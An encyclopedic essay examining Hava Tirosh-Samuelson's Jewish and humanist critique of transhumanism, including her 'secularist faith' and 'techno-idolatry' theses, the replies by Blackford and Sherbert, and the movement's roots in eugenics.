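# Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's religious and humanist critique of transhumanism

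## Tirosh-Samuelson, transhumanism and the Arizona State project

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson is a historian of Jewish philosophy at Arizona State University, where she has taught since 1999 and directed Jewish Studies since 2008. The publications listed on the university's profile *Hava Samuelson* begin with work on the Renaissance rabbi David ben Judah Messer Leon and go on to *Happiness in Premodern Judaism* (2003), a study of virtue, knowledge and well-being. She also edited *Judaism and Ecology* (2002), wrote *Religion and Environment: The Case of Judaism* (2020), and edited a 2008 volume with Christian Wiese on Hans Jonas, the German-Jewish philosopher and early critic of modern technology. Her writing on transhumanism draws on much of this work, especially the premodern idea that happiness depends on character and Jonas's suspicion of plans to redesign the human being. In an interview with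 the theologian Ted Peters, Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), she said that she offers her own understanding of the Jewish tradition and that other Jews might be more open to transhumanism.

Transhumanism is the movement that seeks to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence, through technology. A posthuman is a being, descended from or made by humans, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Tirosh-Samuelson sees transhumanism as the transition to posthuman existence. Transhumanists disagree about whether posthumans would still belong to the human species. In *On Transhumanism*, Sorgner contrasts the futurist Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 and thought they would not, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that they would. This disagreement matters to her critique because a plan to leave the species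 is open to more serious objections than a plan to improve its members.

### Two distinctions

Her fullest account of the terms is in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), an essay in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. In it she distinguishes two groups of writers who use the word "posthumanism" but seldom talk to each other.

Cultural posthumanism comes from philosophy and literary criticism. It draws on thinkers such as Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, who attacked the idea that "Man" has a fixed essence and a privileged place in the world. It also draws on feminist, postcolonial and environmental critics, who pointed to the people and animals this idea had harmed. In Donna Haraway's *Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), the cyborg, part organism and part machine, stands for liberation from the boundaries between nature and culture or human and animal. Technological posthumanism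 comes from engineers and forecasters of robotics and artificial intelligence, among them Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. They expect machines to augment human beings and eventually, after a Singularity, to supersede them. The Singularity is the predicted point at which self-improving machines bring change too fast for humans to follow.

Tirosh-Samuelson argues that the engineers and the cultural critics both deny that there is a stable human nature and think that humans can redesign themselves. Both groups welcome the blurring of the line between human and machine, and both consider separating sex from reproduction. They disagree about the Enlightenment. The engineers see themselves as continuing its project and trust reason to improve the world, while the cultural critics reject its metaphysics and blame it for social harm. She adds that the cultural critics tend to be secular,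 whereas the engineers see technology as a means of salvation.

She goes further and says that both groups want an end to the embodied human. This is hard to accept as a description of the cultural side, because she herself credits Haraway with "a new understanding of human embodiment", which is different from wanting to be rid of bodies. She also relies on the literary critic Katherine Hayles's summary of the posthuman condition, and Hayles has criticised transhumanists for taking their claims out of social and economic context.

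Tirosh-Samuelson also distinguishes two strands within transhumanism. The first seeks enhancement, the use of technologies such as drugs, gene manipulation, embryo selection and neural interfaces to raise human capacities beyond healthy function. She calls this strand straightforwardly secular and places it in the tradition of nineteenth-century naturalism and utilitarianism. The second looks forward to cyber-immortality, in which people upload their minds into computers and live on without biological bodies. She finds in it an apocalyptic mentality and an eschatology, a teaching about the end of history and the final destiny of humanity. This second strand is the main support for her thesis that transhumanism is a secularist faith.

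The distinction is useful but not sharp. Radical life extension means keeping the living body going far beyond present lifespans. She classes it as enhancement, although people who want to postpone death indefinitely want something close to what uploaders want. Critics also have to specify each time which strand they mean, because an objection to uploading does not apply to taking a memory drug.

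### The project and the transhumanists' replies

The critique began as a project at Arizona State University. In 2006 the Metanexus Institute, an organisation devoted to science and religion, gave the university a grant for a programme called "Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism", as part of a lecture series that the John Templeton Foundation supported. Tirosh-Samuelson led it, with colleagues from law, physics, engineering and religious studies. Her Metanexus editorial *Engaging Transhumanism* describes the programme. In the first year a faculty seminar contrasted transhumanism with evolutionary psychology, whose practitioners hold that human nature is largely fixed. The participants agreed to study transhumanism as a social movement and to examine the forces behind it. In the second year the engineer Braden Allenby and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz lectured on technology and culture.

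A workshop followed on 24 and 25 April 2008, and Metanexus published the workshop's five papers that June in its online magazine, *The Global Spiral*. Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology, described the transhumanist future as a technofantasy, a kind of magical thinking that ignores how ambiguous real devices are. Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication from which much of transhumanist thinking descends, was a step towards antihumanism. Andrew Pickering, who had studied the British cyberneticians, found transhumanists unimaginative by comparison. Peters, a Lutheran, thought them naive about the human tendency to use good inventions for evil. Hayles was the most generous of the five. She disliked the rhetoric but gave transhumanists credit for asking where humans and their tools are heading as they evolve together.

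Many transhumanists thought the issue misrepresented them. Russell Blackford (2008) replied to the editorial within the month in *On "Engaging Transhumanism"*. Blackford, an Australian philosopher, edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which was sympathetic to enhancement. He liked her opening description of transhumanism as "a cluster of futuristic scenarios", and he agreed that transhumanists regard the species as a work in progress. But he objected that she soon let one scenario stand for the whole cluster, the one in which genetic engineering leads to posthumans who defeat death by moving their minds into machines. Blackford allowed that many enthusiasts believe this. Others in the movement doubt that anyone will ever copy a mind into a computer, or that the copy would be the same person. Transhumanists also disagree about the Singularity, which some treat only as a limit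 on prediction and others do not believe in.

Blackford blamed much of the distortion on a single book, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution* (2006), which he said most transhumanists he knew disliked. Tirosh-Samuelson took from Young the idea that evolution has a purpose and that humanity is its peak. She also presented transhumanism as opposed to environmentalists and their resistance to heavy logging and industrial pollution. Blackford answered that none of this follows from wanting to improve human capacities. Someone can favour genetic enhancement and still oppose the felling of old forests, believe in God, or accept that evolution gave human beings a definite nature. In his account, the movement's unifying idea is a "radical technological meliorism", the conviction that technology can and should make people better, partly by changing their bodies.

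Blackford has the stronger case on environmentalism, because Tirosh-Samuelson attributes that position to all transhumanists but cites only Young for it. His complaint about uploading is weaker, because a critic may fairly respond to what many adherents believe if she says whom she is answering. Her later work partly addresses his objections. The *Zygon* essay takes its definition from Bostrom's own introduction to transhumanism, distinguishes enhancement from cyber-immortality, and cites the sociologist James Hughes on the movement's internal disputes. She still generalised in the Peters interview, however, saying without qualification that transhumanists "want to see the human species become obsolete", a description that fits Moravec much better than it fits Bostrom.

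Transhumanists responded in February 2009 in a second issue of the magazine, edited by the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More. Gregory Hansell and William Grassie then drew on both issues for *H+/-: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2011), whose title plays on "H+", the movement's abbreviation for enhanced humanity. Metanexus' introduction, *Humans Plus or Minus*, concedes that the original issue was "uniformly critical" and explains the book's order: a historical overview by Tirosh-Samuelson, the case for transhumanism, three pairs of essays, and a last group of critics. In the pairs, Max More answers Ihde, Blackford answers Peters, and Michael LaTorra answers Pickering.

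Eva Žáčková, in a Czech review of *H+/–*, considered Tirosh-Samuelson's chapter a very good introduction to the subject, though a conventional one that follows the familiar histories of the movement. She also complained that it treats serious problems too lightly to persuade, naming the gap between rich and poor and the unforeseeable effects of intervention. The complaint is fair on inequality, since the version that Metanexus published as *H-: Engaging Transhumanism* covers that gap in barely a clause.

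### The edited volumes

The largest product of the grant is *Building Better Humans?: Refocusing the Debate on Transhumanism* (2012), which Tirosh-Samuelson edited with Kenneth Mossman, a professor of health physics at Arizona State. Besides asking whether particular enhancements are safe or feasible, the contributors examine transhumanism as "a cultural phenomenon, an ideology, and a philosophy", the focus the seminar had settled on in its first year. Tirosh-Samuelson told R&D World, for an article also titled *Building Better Humans?* (2012), that she wanted to start a conversation so that people would at least know what was at stake.

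The 520-page book has four parts, covering world religions, medical enhancement, the human person, and transhumanism as a vision of the future. Eugene Clay writes on Orthodox Christianity and on Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian who called on humanity to unite in raising the dead by scientific means. Gary Marchant and Alexandra López ask whether governments could regulate enhancement at all. Michael White writes on responsibility and prenatal enhancement. R&D World highlighted a case on this subject from the book, in which doctors alter an embryo so that the adult will be exceptionally good at concentrating on a task. That adult, now a parent, later fails to respond to the cries of a drowning child. The question is whether the parent is to blame, given that someone else chose the trait before birth. In his own chapter, Mossman calls the boundary between therapy and enhancement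 fuzzy, which is a problem for both supporters and critics who base an argument on it.

Most of the chapters are critical, and no leading transhumanist contributed, so the book lacks the replies found in *H+/-*. In *Volume of Criticism of H+ Published* (2012), the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank friendly to the movement, labelled the whole collection "anti-H+ essays". The bioethicist Devan Stahl (2017), reviewing *Building Better Humans?* for the journal *NanoEthics*, was kinder and called it "a welcome contribution to the transdisciplinary debates over transhumanism". Booksellers quote that line to promote Tirosh-Samuelson and Mossman's book, so it is weak evidence of how scholars received it.

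A further grant, from 2012 to 2014, funded a study of "the transhumanist imagination" by Tirosh-Samuelson and her colleague J. Benjamin Hurlbut. The two edited *Perfecting Human Futures: Transhumanist Visions and Technological Imaginations* (2016), which was also reviewed in *NanoEthics*, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). The grant's subtitle, "Innovation, Secularization, and Eschatology", shows the change of interest. The earlier volume has chapters on regulation and immunology, while the later work examines how visions of the future surrounding new technology affect people now.

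### Huxley, Haldane, Bernal and eugenics

Tirosh-Samuelson traces the movement's origins to three friends in 1920s England, whom she calls the "prophets of transhumanism". Julian Huxley (1887–1975), an evolutionary biologist, used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for what he had earlier called evolutionary humanism. He wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution and fulfil its potential, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He did not believe in the supernatural, but he wrote freely of destiny and the sacred, and he published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927. He was also a committed eugenicist. He wrote about eugenics through the 1930s and 1940s and became president of the Eugenics Society in 1959, long after eugenics had been discredited.

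J. B. S. Haldane (1892–1964), a geneticist, was more guarded. He criticized writers on eugenics who knew little about heredity or who picked their evidence to suit a social programme. But he too gave eugenics a large role in the ideal society, and in *Daedalus* he called the "biological inventor", who would now be called a genetic engineer, the most romantic figure of his time. J. D. Bernal (1901–1971), a crystallographer, also supported eugenics, although he speculated more about machines. He expected science to replace religion, and he foresaw a mechanical man who would be a "break in organic evolution". Both men joined the Communist Party, and Bernal remained a communist all his life.

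In Tirosh-Samuelson's account, the Nazis' crimes discredited eugenics and the hope of a better world imposed from the centre. The ideas returned through cybernetics in the 1940s, science fiction, the writings of FM-2030 from the late 1960s, More's "Principles of Extropy" in the 1980s, and the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom founded with David Pearce in 1998. She concludes in the *Zygon* essay that today's enhancement project has much in common with the eugenics movement "and its particular biases", whether transhumanists like it or not.

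R&D World reports that transhumanists themselves point to Huxley and Haldane as founding fathers. It is less clear what to infer from this ancestry. Tracing an idea's history can show that it is older than its advocates suppose, and can help critics see what to examine. If Haldane, who was sympathetic to eugenics, saw its promoters bend the evidence to fit their social prejudices, it is reasonable to ask who now decides which traits count as improvements.

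Transhumanism's history does not show that living transhumanists share the opinions of their forerunners. Haldane and Bernal put their hopes in a planned society, while More's principles include self-direction and an open society, so transhumanism does not automatically inherit the coercion that made eugenics infamous. Huxley's idea of "man remaining man" differs greatly from Moravec's robots, and Tirosh-Samuelson acknowledges significant differences between Huxley and the present movement. An idea is also not false because an early proponent held embarrassing views. Biologists do not reject the contents of Huxley's *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* because of his ties to the Eugenics Society.

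Turning the resemblance into an objection requires an argument about what people propose to do now. She has two available, and neither depends on what Huxley wrote about eugenics. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom she discusses in the *Zygon* essay, objects to what he calls "liberal eugenics", the genetic design of children in a free society, because it gives the designer power over a person who is entitled to direct his or her own life. By her account, Jonas distinguished the removal of genetic disease from "positive" eugenics, the attempt to improve on healthy nature. He argued that people who set out to improve on nature cannot appeal to nature for a standard of what is better, and he saw no other standard they could use.

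## Is transhumanism a religion, and is it idolatry?

In 2012 Tirosh-Samuelson argued that transhumanism is a secularist faith, her name for an outlook in which people turn religious hopes into secular ones and expect technology to fulfil them. In 2021 she called transhumanism idolatry. An atheist could accept the first claim, since it only describes what kind of movement transhumanism is, but the charge of idolatry is a condemnation that depends on beliefs about God.

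### The argument of 2012

In the *Zygon* essay, Tirosh-Samuelson starts from features that scholars find in at least some world religions, including belief in supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, ritual, prayer, a moral code, religious feelings, and a worldview tied to a way of life and a social group. She then says that transhumanists, like followers of traditional religions, pursue perfection, want to rid society of poverty, sickness and suffering, believe that the future will necessarily be better than the past, and seek transcendence, an existence beyond ordinary human limits. They also share an eschatology with the Western monotheisms, but expect to reach the end of history by human effort alone. The main difference, she says, is that transhumanists rely on technology, whereas religious believers rely on prayer, ritual, meditation and moral discipline.

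The two lists hardly overlap. The second omits the supernatural beings, prayer and ritual of the first, and adds belief in progress. Tirosh-Samuelson partly closes this gap in her conclusion, where she says transhumanism has authoritative texts, doctrines and leaders, as well as shared values. She also predicts that it will eventually develop rituals, and so concedes that it had none in 2012.

Tirosh-Samuelson next compares transhumanism to new religious movements, the scholarly term for young groups outside the established traditions. She relies on Amarnath Amarasingam, who classed futurology, the forecasting of technological futures, as one of them. He says such groups serve the needs of individual members, claim lost or newly discovered knowledge, and offer intense experiences. They are loosely organised and almost always depend on a charismatic leader, without whom they may fall apart.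 She thinks this describes transhumanism, especially the strand that hopes for cyber-immortality, and that Kurzweil is such a leader, with a personal cult like any guru's. The comparison fits Kurzweil's admirers but fits the whole movement poorly, because Bostrom, Pearce and More built up its organisations and principles without him.

Kurzweil is also her main example of religious content. She follows the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the forecasts of salvation published by Kurzweil, Moravec and other AI enthusiasts. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt estranged from a corrupt world and expected a complete break with it, followed by a new age. Kurzweil is estranged from the limits of biological life and expects the Singularity to break with them, after which people will live in cyberspace with virtual bodies. Both regard the outcome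 as certain. The ancient writers trusted God to bring it about, whereas Kurzweil trusts evolution, which he thinks will favour artificial intelligence over human intelligence.

She also cites Kurzweil and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, a transhumanist who worked at the US National Science Foundation. Kurzweil told *Rolling Stone* that technology might resurrect his dead father. Bainbridge predicted that technological immortality would "put religions largely out of business" and coined the word "infocide" for the destruction of stored personalities by religious fanatics. He evidently thinks that transhumanists and churches compete to offer the same thing, eternal life.

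Tirosh-Samuelson concludes that transhumanism suits a "postsecular" age. Habermas and other theorists use this word for a time when religion has returned to public debate in societies that thought they had outgrown it. Transhumanists combine Enlightenment confidence in reason with a promise of salvation, and she thinks this mixture explains why a movement of about 5,000 people has had so much influence. She does not test that explanation against a simpler one, that many people want longer, healthier lives and have seen medicine improve.

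### Does the definition cover too much?

Communists also believed in human perfectibility, progress, the abolition of poverty and a final stage of history. Tirosh-Samuelson herself says that Huxley's "religion without revelation" had much in common with communism, and she describes Bernal's faith in science as a secularized devotion. But if communism and transhumanism are both secularist faiths, the label does little to identify what is distinctive about either. Her evidence about Kurzweil is better because it is more specific. Immortality, the raising of the dead and minds with godlike powers are old religious hopes, and ordinary communists did not promise them. This evidence supports her thesis for Kurzweil, Moravec and Bainbridge, but does little to support it for the enhancement strand, which she calls secular in the same essay.

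A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, objects that such definitions miss what religion is about. Biblical religion, on this account, is about a God who created the world, acts in it and expects certain conduct from people, and most transhumanists don't believe in such a God. Transhumanism might qualify as a religion if the word meant a strongly held guide to life that depends on faith, but the writer compares this to calling Coke a substitute for red wine because both are dark and drinkable. Transhumanists also admire pride, while believers admire humility.

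This is a good objection to Tirosh-Samuelson's claim that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", but it is weaker against her more careful statement that transhumanism is a hybrid. The writer has also limited the discussion to biblical religion, as he acknowledges when replying to readers, and many forms of Buddhism would fail his test too. Her own argument depends on the difference he points to, since she could not accuse transhumanists of putting technology in God's place if they were practising another version of biblical religion.

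Most transhumanists say they are secular, and Bostrom calls the movement an "extension of secular humanism". That does not refute Tirosh-Samuelson, because people can have an ideology without recognising it as one, but what transhumanists say is still evidence of what they hope for and how firmly they hope for it. Even Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist who wanted the movement to define itself as a religion, distinguished believing that better technology is possible and desirable from the certainty of faith. Someone who gives mind uploading a one-in-ten chance, and would lower the figure if neuroscientists found new obstacles, does not have faith in it in any ordinary sense.

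Resembling a religion is not a fault in a view, either. Tirosh-Samuelson is a committed Jew, so she can hardly use "religion" as a term of abuse. But the resemblance gives secular transhumanists a reason to check their forecasts. People wanted to live forever long before anyone built a computer, so a prediction that they will be able to by a convenient date deserves extra suspicion. Secular transhumanists would still have to examine the prediction itself. Michael Sherbert, in his dissertation *Transhumanism* (2024), also argues that the movement carries on Christian ideas in secular form, including the defeat of death and faith in a fixed messianic future. He considers some of these inherited ideas beneficial and others dangerous.

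In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) take up Tirosh-Samuelson's thesis but use a different test for religion. They follow the psychologist William James, who defined religion as what individuals feel and do in relation to whatever they consider divine. James thought mystical experiences are hard to put into words, seem to convey knowledge, do not last, and come over a person as if from outside. Horváth and Lovász look for such experiences among transhumanists. They cite Jon Bialecki's ethnography of Mormon transhumanists, in which a mother remembers an emergency in childbirth and her gratitude to the machines that "brought my son life". They conclude that transhumanism can function as a religion to the extent that it produces experiences of something beyond the human.

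Their test has the advantage that researchers could apply it by interviewing people, which Tirosh-Samuelson did not do. But their best examples come from Mormons, who already had a religion, so these examples do not show that an atheist who reads Bostrom has religious experiences. Horváth and Lovász also notice a tension in her account. She quotes with approval Geraci's description of Apocalyptic AI as a "technoreligion for the masses", yet she describes new religious movements as guarding special knowledge for the few.

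### From secularist faith to idolatry

The *Zygon* essay is mostly descriptive. Tirosh-Samuelson writes that people may dislike where transhumanists are heading but should try to understand them. She had been harsher in an earlier essay for Religion Dispatches, *The Immorality of Immortality*, where she called the indefinite postponement of death the highest form of human hubris and a rebellion against God. In August 2016, she told a lecture audience that transhumanism had turned science into a mystic cult that sought transcendence through human extinction, according to The Chautauquan Daily's *Tirosh-Samuelson isn't down with transhumanism* (2016).

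Tirosh-Samuelson sets out her full theological charge of idolatry in *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism* (2021), an article in the German review *Theologische Literaturzeitung*. Sherbert (2025) quotes its main passages in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*. Tirosh-Samuelson draws on the philosophers Moshe Halbertal and Avishai Margalit, who hold that the Jewish ban on idolatry forbids both the worship of other gods and any representation that claims to capture God's essence. In her account, a religious image should be a sign that directs the worshipper to a god, but for the idolater "the idol takes the place of the god".

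Tirosh-Samuelson argues that transhumanism is techno-idolatry. Idolatry means venerating something that is not God as if it were God, and she holds that expecting salvation from a thing puts it in God's place. In her account, transhumanists expect human-made technology to save people from death and suffering, and they look forward to superintelligent machines as gods. Because people made the technology, she concludes that those who venerate it are really worshipping themselves.

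The argument depends mostly on the third step, which she does not defend separately. Few transhumanists pray to a computer or believe that one created the world. To call them idolaters, she must hold that whatever people trust to save them is their god, whether or not they call it that. This is the functional approach of 2012, now used to condemn transhumanism. She told Peters in the Patheos interview that people have always idolized money, fame, physical prowess and power, and now idolize technology. Understood this broadly, the charge makes sense even for people who believe in no gods. But it also applies to misers and sports fans, so it no longer distinguishes transhumanism as a rival religion.

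Tirosh-Samuelson gives a more specific reason when she distinguishes imitating God from being God. She reads Judaism as teaching that people should become like God in their conduct while remaining creatures. Her example in Religion Dispatches is Moses. The medieval philosopher Maimonides thought that Moses knew more about reality than any other human being, but still insisted that Moses was neither an angel nor God. Transhumanists, she says, want technology to turn humans into gods. She admits to Peters that ideas of deification occur in the ancient Enoch literature and in Jewish mysticism, but says that most forms of Judaism distinguish imitating God from being God.

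The boundary is clear enough when Kurzweil or Moravec imagines minds spreading through the universe, but much less clear for a modest enhancement. A person with perfect memory who lived to 150 would still not have created the world and could die in an accident.

In *The Transhumanist Pied Pipers* (2022), a chapter in a book on religious transhumanism that Peters co-edited, she also accused transhumanists of false messianism, because they promise a redemption that human technology cannot bring. This charge differs from idolatry, since someone can promise a false redemption without worshipping anything. In the interview that followed the book, she said that humans cannot know the remote future and do not fully control it. Jews hope for a messianic age, which many connect with bodily resurrection, but for her that age remains an aspiration. She had already written in *Religion Dispatches* that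 people risk disaster when they mistake an ideal for a description of something they can bring about.

An atheist can accept part of this criticism. Political movements certain of a perfect future have excused terrible acts in its name, and a forecaster who treats the Singularity as inevitable may likewise dismiss the people it would harm. But the theological claim that redemption requires God has no force for someone who doesn't expect redemption.

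Other Jewish thinkers take a more favourable view than Tirosh-Samuelson of changing what nature provides. Navon, in *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, presents human invention as a religious task. He reads the end of the creation story to mean that God left the world unfinished so that people could complete it. In one rabbinic story, a Roman asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are better. Akiva shows him ears of wheat and white bread, then raw flax and finished garments, and says that the human works are better. He adds that the human body likewise needs circumcision to be complete. Joseph Ber Soloveitchik, a nineteenth-century rabbi, concluded from the story that the task of completing creation is so important that Jews carry a sign of it in their flesh.

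Navon does not endorse transhumanism. He cites the medieval commentator Nachmanides's view that people who cross species deny that God made the world well, and he reads the Tower of Babel story as condemning people who build for their own glory. Tirosh-Samuelson also calls humans God's partners and praises the Jewish welcome for biotechnology. But if the body was unfinished from the start, altering it is not in itself an offence against God, so she has to show that a particular alteration serves a bad purpose.

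### Sherbert's reply

Sherbert objects that Tirosh-Samuelson treats "fetish" and "idol" as the same thing, as when she writes that "the fetish becomes a substitute for God". He does not dispute the biblical ban on idols. The word "fetish" comes from a Portuguese term for a charm and ultimately from the Latin for "artificial". In the sense he prefers, a fetish is a made object through which people relate to something absent or unseen, while an idol replaces the unseen thing and ends the search for it.

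He takes the theory from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Derrida used "supplement" to mean an addition that also reveals a lack in the thing it is added to. A prosthetic leg, for example, helps a person walk but also shows that a leg is missing. He thought that all cultures give meaning to the objects they make in this way, so fetishism is not a vice peculiar to transhumanists. He also held that a messianic hope stays genuine only while its object is still to come, and that people who identify the messiah with a definite person, machine or date have made an idol.

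Sherbert's main examples are Jewish. Worshippers bind tefillin, small boxes containing passages of the Torah, to the body. The shofar is the ram's horn blown at the New Year and on the Day of Atonement. Jews revere both because they direct attention to God, but do not worship them or suppose that God is inside. Judaism also recognises the danger that people will forget this, as the Israelites did with the Golden Calf. Sherbert argues that artificial intelligence and brain-computer interfaces can have a similar role for transhumanists, as signs of a hope that remains open to revision. They become idols when people treat the outcome as certain, and his example is Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity.

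Sherbert adds that Tirosh-Samuelson treats a varied movement as a single creed. She writes that transhumanists reject a transcendent God, but the Mormon Transhumanist Association connects radical enhancement with Latter-day Saint teaching, and Christian transhumanists see technology as a way to continue God's creative work. Others who talk of "becoming gods" may be speaking metaphorically. Sherbert also thinks she blames transhumanism for harms that belong to digital capitalism in general, including the conduct of technology companies.

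Tirosh-Samuelson has a good answer to Sherbert's comparison of brain implants to tefillin. Jews wear tefillin because they believe that God commanded it, and the God to whom tefillin point does not depend on them. A secular transhumanist's implant points to a future of more technology. Sherbert calls that future open, but that does not make it a God. His comparison therefore fails for secular transhumanists. This does not prove that they are idolaters, since nobody calls a carpenter an idolater for trusting a hammer, which does not point to God either.

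Sherbert and Tirosh-Samuelson hardly disagree about Kurzweil. Sherbert's rule that a promised future must not be treated as certain is close to Tirosh-Samuelson's view that the messianic age remains an aspiration.

She has no good answer to the objection that transhumanism is diverse. In 2018 she wrote that the movement is so varied that it is hard to generalise about, and in the *Zygon* essay she noted that the Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious affiliate of the World Transhumanist Association. Mormons believe that God progresses and that humans can become like him. She may think this is bad theology, but she would then be disagreeing with Mormon doctrine, because Mormon transhumanists use technology to serve the God they worship. Christian transhumanists also keep God as the source of salvation. Her argument from substitution does not apply to either group unless she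 can show that they have in practice moved their trust from God to machines.

### When hope becomes worship

Suppose a woman with paralysed hands hopes that a neural implant will let her use them again, reads every trial report and thinks about little else. The strength of her hope does not make it worship, and Tirosh-Samuelson has no reason to object to it, since Jewish teaching, as she presents it, regards the physician as God's partner in healing. Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher and theologian, makes the same point in a reply to Tirosh-Samuelson that Peters published in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*. He insists that a neural device that reverses paralysis is treatment and that AI-assisted cancer diagnosis is not posthumanism.

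Now suppose that the implant works, and she comes to believe that its makers will also abolish death. She gives them her savings and neglects her children to promote the company. When a trial fails, she says that the doubters lack vision. She now hopes for release from mortality itself, lets no evidence count against that hope, and puts it above every other obligation. Tirosh-Samuelson could reasonably call this idolatry. A researcher on ageing who also hopes to abolish death, but abandons a drug when it fails in mice and still looks after his family, has only the first of these traits. If that alone is enough for idolatry, the charge condemns the ambition to abolish death however people pursue it.

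Literal worship does occur. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded a church devoted to artificial intelligence. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in February 2021 and announced its return in November 2023, saying that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. He spoke of things that can see and know everything and guide people as a God would. Tirosh-Samuelson's definition fits him exactly, but most supporters of enhancement bear little resemblance to worshippers.

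The charge is strongest for people who share her premises. A Jew or Christian who believes that only God saves has reason to worry about expecting salvation from a machine. In *Technological Salvation?*, Peters quotes a 2025 text, which he credits to Pope Francis, that likewise defines idolatry as substituting a human artifact for God. An atheist can reply that nothing has replaced God, because God doesn't exist.

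People who don't believe in God can still make a version of this complaint. In Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein calls tech "a religion with operational power" and says that people have come to see its tools as gods. An atheist can agree that some people trust machines and their makers far more than the evidence warrants, and give up too much for them. But this is an accusation of bad judgement, which the accuser has to prove for each person. It doesn't apply to an atheist who hopes for a longer life, keeps track of the evidence and looks after her children.

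## Embodiment, death and human perfection

Bostrom's claim that transhumanism extends secular humanism is awkward for a humanist who opposes transhumanism. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* he looks for forerunners as far back as Greek myth, where the engineer Daedalus extends human abilities without magic. Tirosh-Samuelson partly agrees with him about this ancestry. In her long Metanexus essay she calls transhumanism "an outgrowth of modern humanism" and describes it as secular, rationalist and concerned with individual happiness. She disagrees with Bostrom about where it leads. Writing as a "Jewish humanist" in a 2026 debate that Peters published, she recalled that the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had asked humanity in 1955 to choose between "robotism and humanism", and she made clear that she thought transhumanists had chosen robotism.

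Other scholars are just as divided over whether transhumanism is a form of humanism. Abou Farman reports in The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology that some analysts consider it humanism "on steroids". He adds that transhumanists often claim the Enlightenment as their heritage while predicting a radical break with human history. A contributor to the anthropology blog CASTAC (2017) denies that transhumanism is a humanism at all, because its ideas are full of anxiety about extinction and enthusiasm for non-human flourishing.

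Much of this dispute is about what "humanism" means. Tirosh-Samuelson notes that some writers use the word for secularism and scientific rationality, while others use it for the belief that all people share a core humanity. Bostrom is right in the first sense, but in the second, transhumanists who want to replace that core are abandoning humanism. Whether they would be wrong to do so depends on whether people have good reason to keep human nature as it is.

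### Human nature

Tirosh-Samuelson draws on the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, fellows of the Arizona State project in 2006–07, for a scientific account of human nature. They hold that natural selection gave the human mind mechanisms specialised for particular tasks, and that these are part of a universal human nature. Cosmides therefore objects to germline engineering, which makes genetic changes that children inherit. Such changes would alter a complex system that evolved to solve problems of survival and reproduction, with unknown side effects.

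Tooby accepts what he calls the Enlightenment strand of transhumanism because people have augmented themselves for centuries with inventions such as writing, calculus and antibiotics. He objects to predictions that the species will change dramatically, and he warns against confusing evolution with progress.

Tirosh-Samuelson also reports the reply that humans evolved and so need not stop at their present form. The philosopher David Buller argues that evolutionary theory gives no basis for treating psychological adaptations as a human "nature". She answers that evolutionary psychologists accept slow change under natural selection and reject only rapid, deliberate redesign.

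That answer supports caution, but it doesn't show that human nature is worth preserving. Selection favours traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those traits make anyone good or happy. Tooby himself gives infanticide as an example of a product of selection that people hate. If scientists could safely remove a disposition to kill infants, its evolutionary origin would be no reason to leave it in place. Cosmides argues that they don't know enough to do this safely. Jonas similarly worried about inherited changes, which people may be unable to reverse, and added that apparently useless genes might matter to later adaptation. These are good reasons to be slow with germline engineering, but much weaker reasons to oppose a memory drug that an adult can stop taking.

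### Happiness and the effort to become perfect

In the Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson draws on the history of ideas about happiness to criticize transhumanism. Aristotle thought happiness was the flourishing of a whole life, an objective condition that depends on exercising human capacities, above all reason. Jewish, Muslim and Christian thinkers later gave this idea a religious meaning. By the nineteenth century, utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham understood happiness as a balance of pleasure over pain.

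Tirosh-Samuelson believes that transhumanists inherited Bentham's idea of happiness. She says that because they regard happiness as something to be engineered, they have no use for virtue, the character traits that people must cultivate to flourish. She is most uneasy about technology that would produce pleasant sensations all the time. She thinks art and philosophy could not have existed without insecurity and anxiety.

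Her evidence that transhumanists are hedonists is thin. She concedes that the Transhumanist Declaration does not discuss happiness directly, so she relies on More. But More wrote of "flourishing", and the rational thinking he recommends is closer to Aristotle than to Bentham. Also, not all transhumanists ignore virtue. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, argued that the two sides could agree about virtue. Her worry fits Pearce better, since he has long called for using biotechnology to abolish suffering. Even so, someone can want a cure for depression without wanting to lose every anxious thought.

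Tirosh-Samuelson presented her argument about perfection in a March 2017 lecture on "the misguided transhumanist vision" at a Berkeley conference sponsored by the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (2017), and in an article of the same title, *In Pursuit of Perfection* (2018). According to Sherbert, she admits that she may be treating transhumanism as more unified than it is, but thinks this is necessary for understanding its cultural significance.

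In the Patheos interview, she told Peters that her ideal of perfection is "asymptotic". People approach it through ethical effort and the acquisition of virtues, but nobody reaches it in this life. She describes the goal in the terms of the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished I-It relations, in which a person treats something as an object to use or study, from I-Thou relations, in which a person meets another as a whole being. Becoming perfect would mean sustaining I-Thou relations over time, but they quickly turn back into I-It relations.

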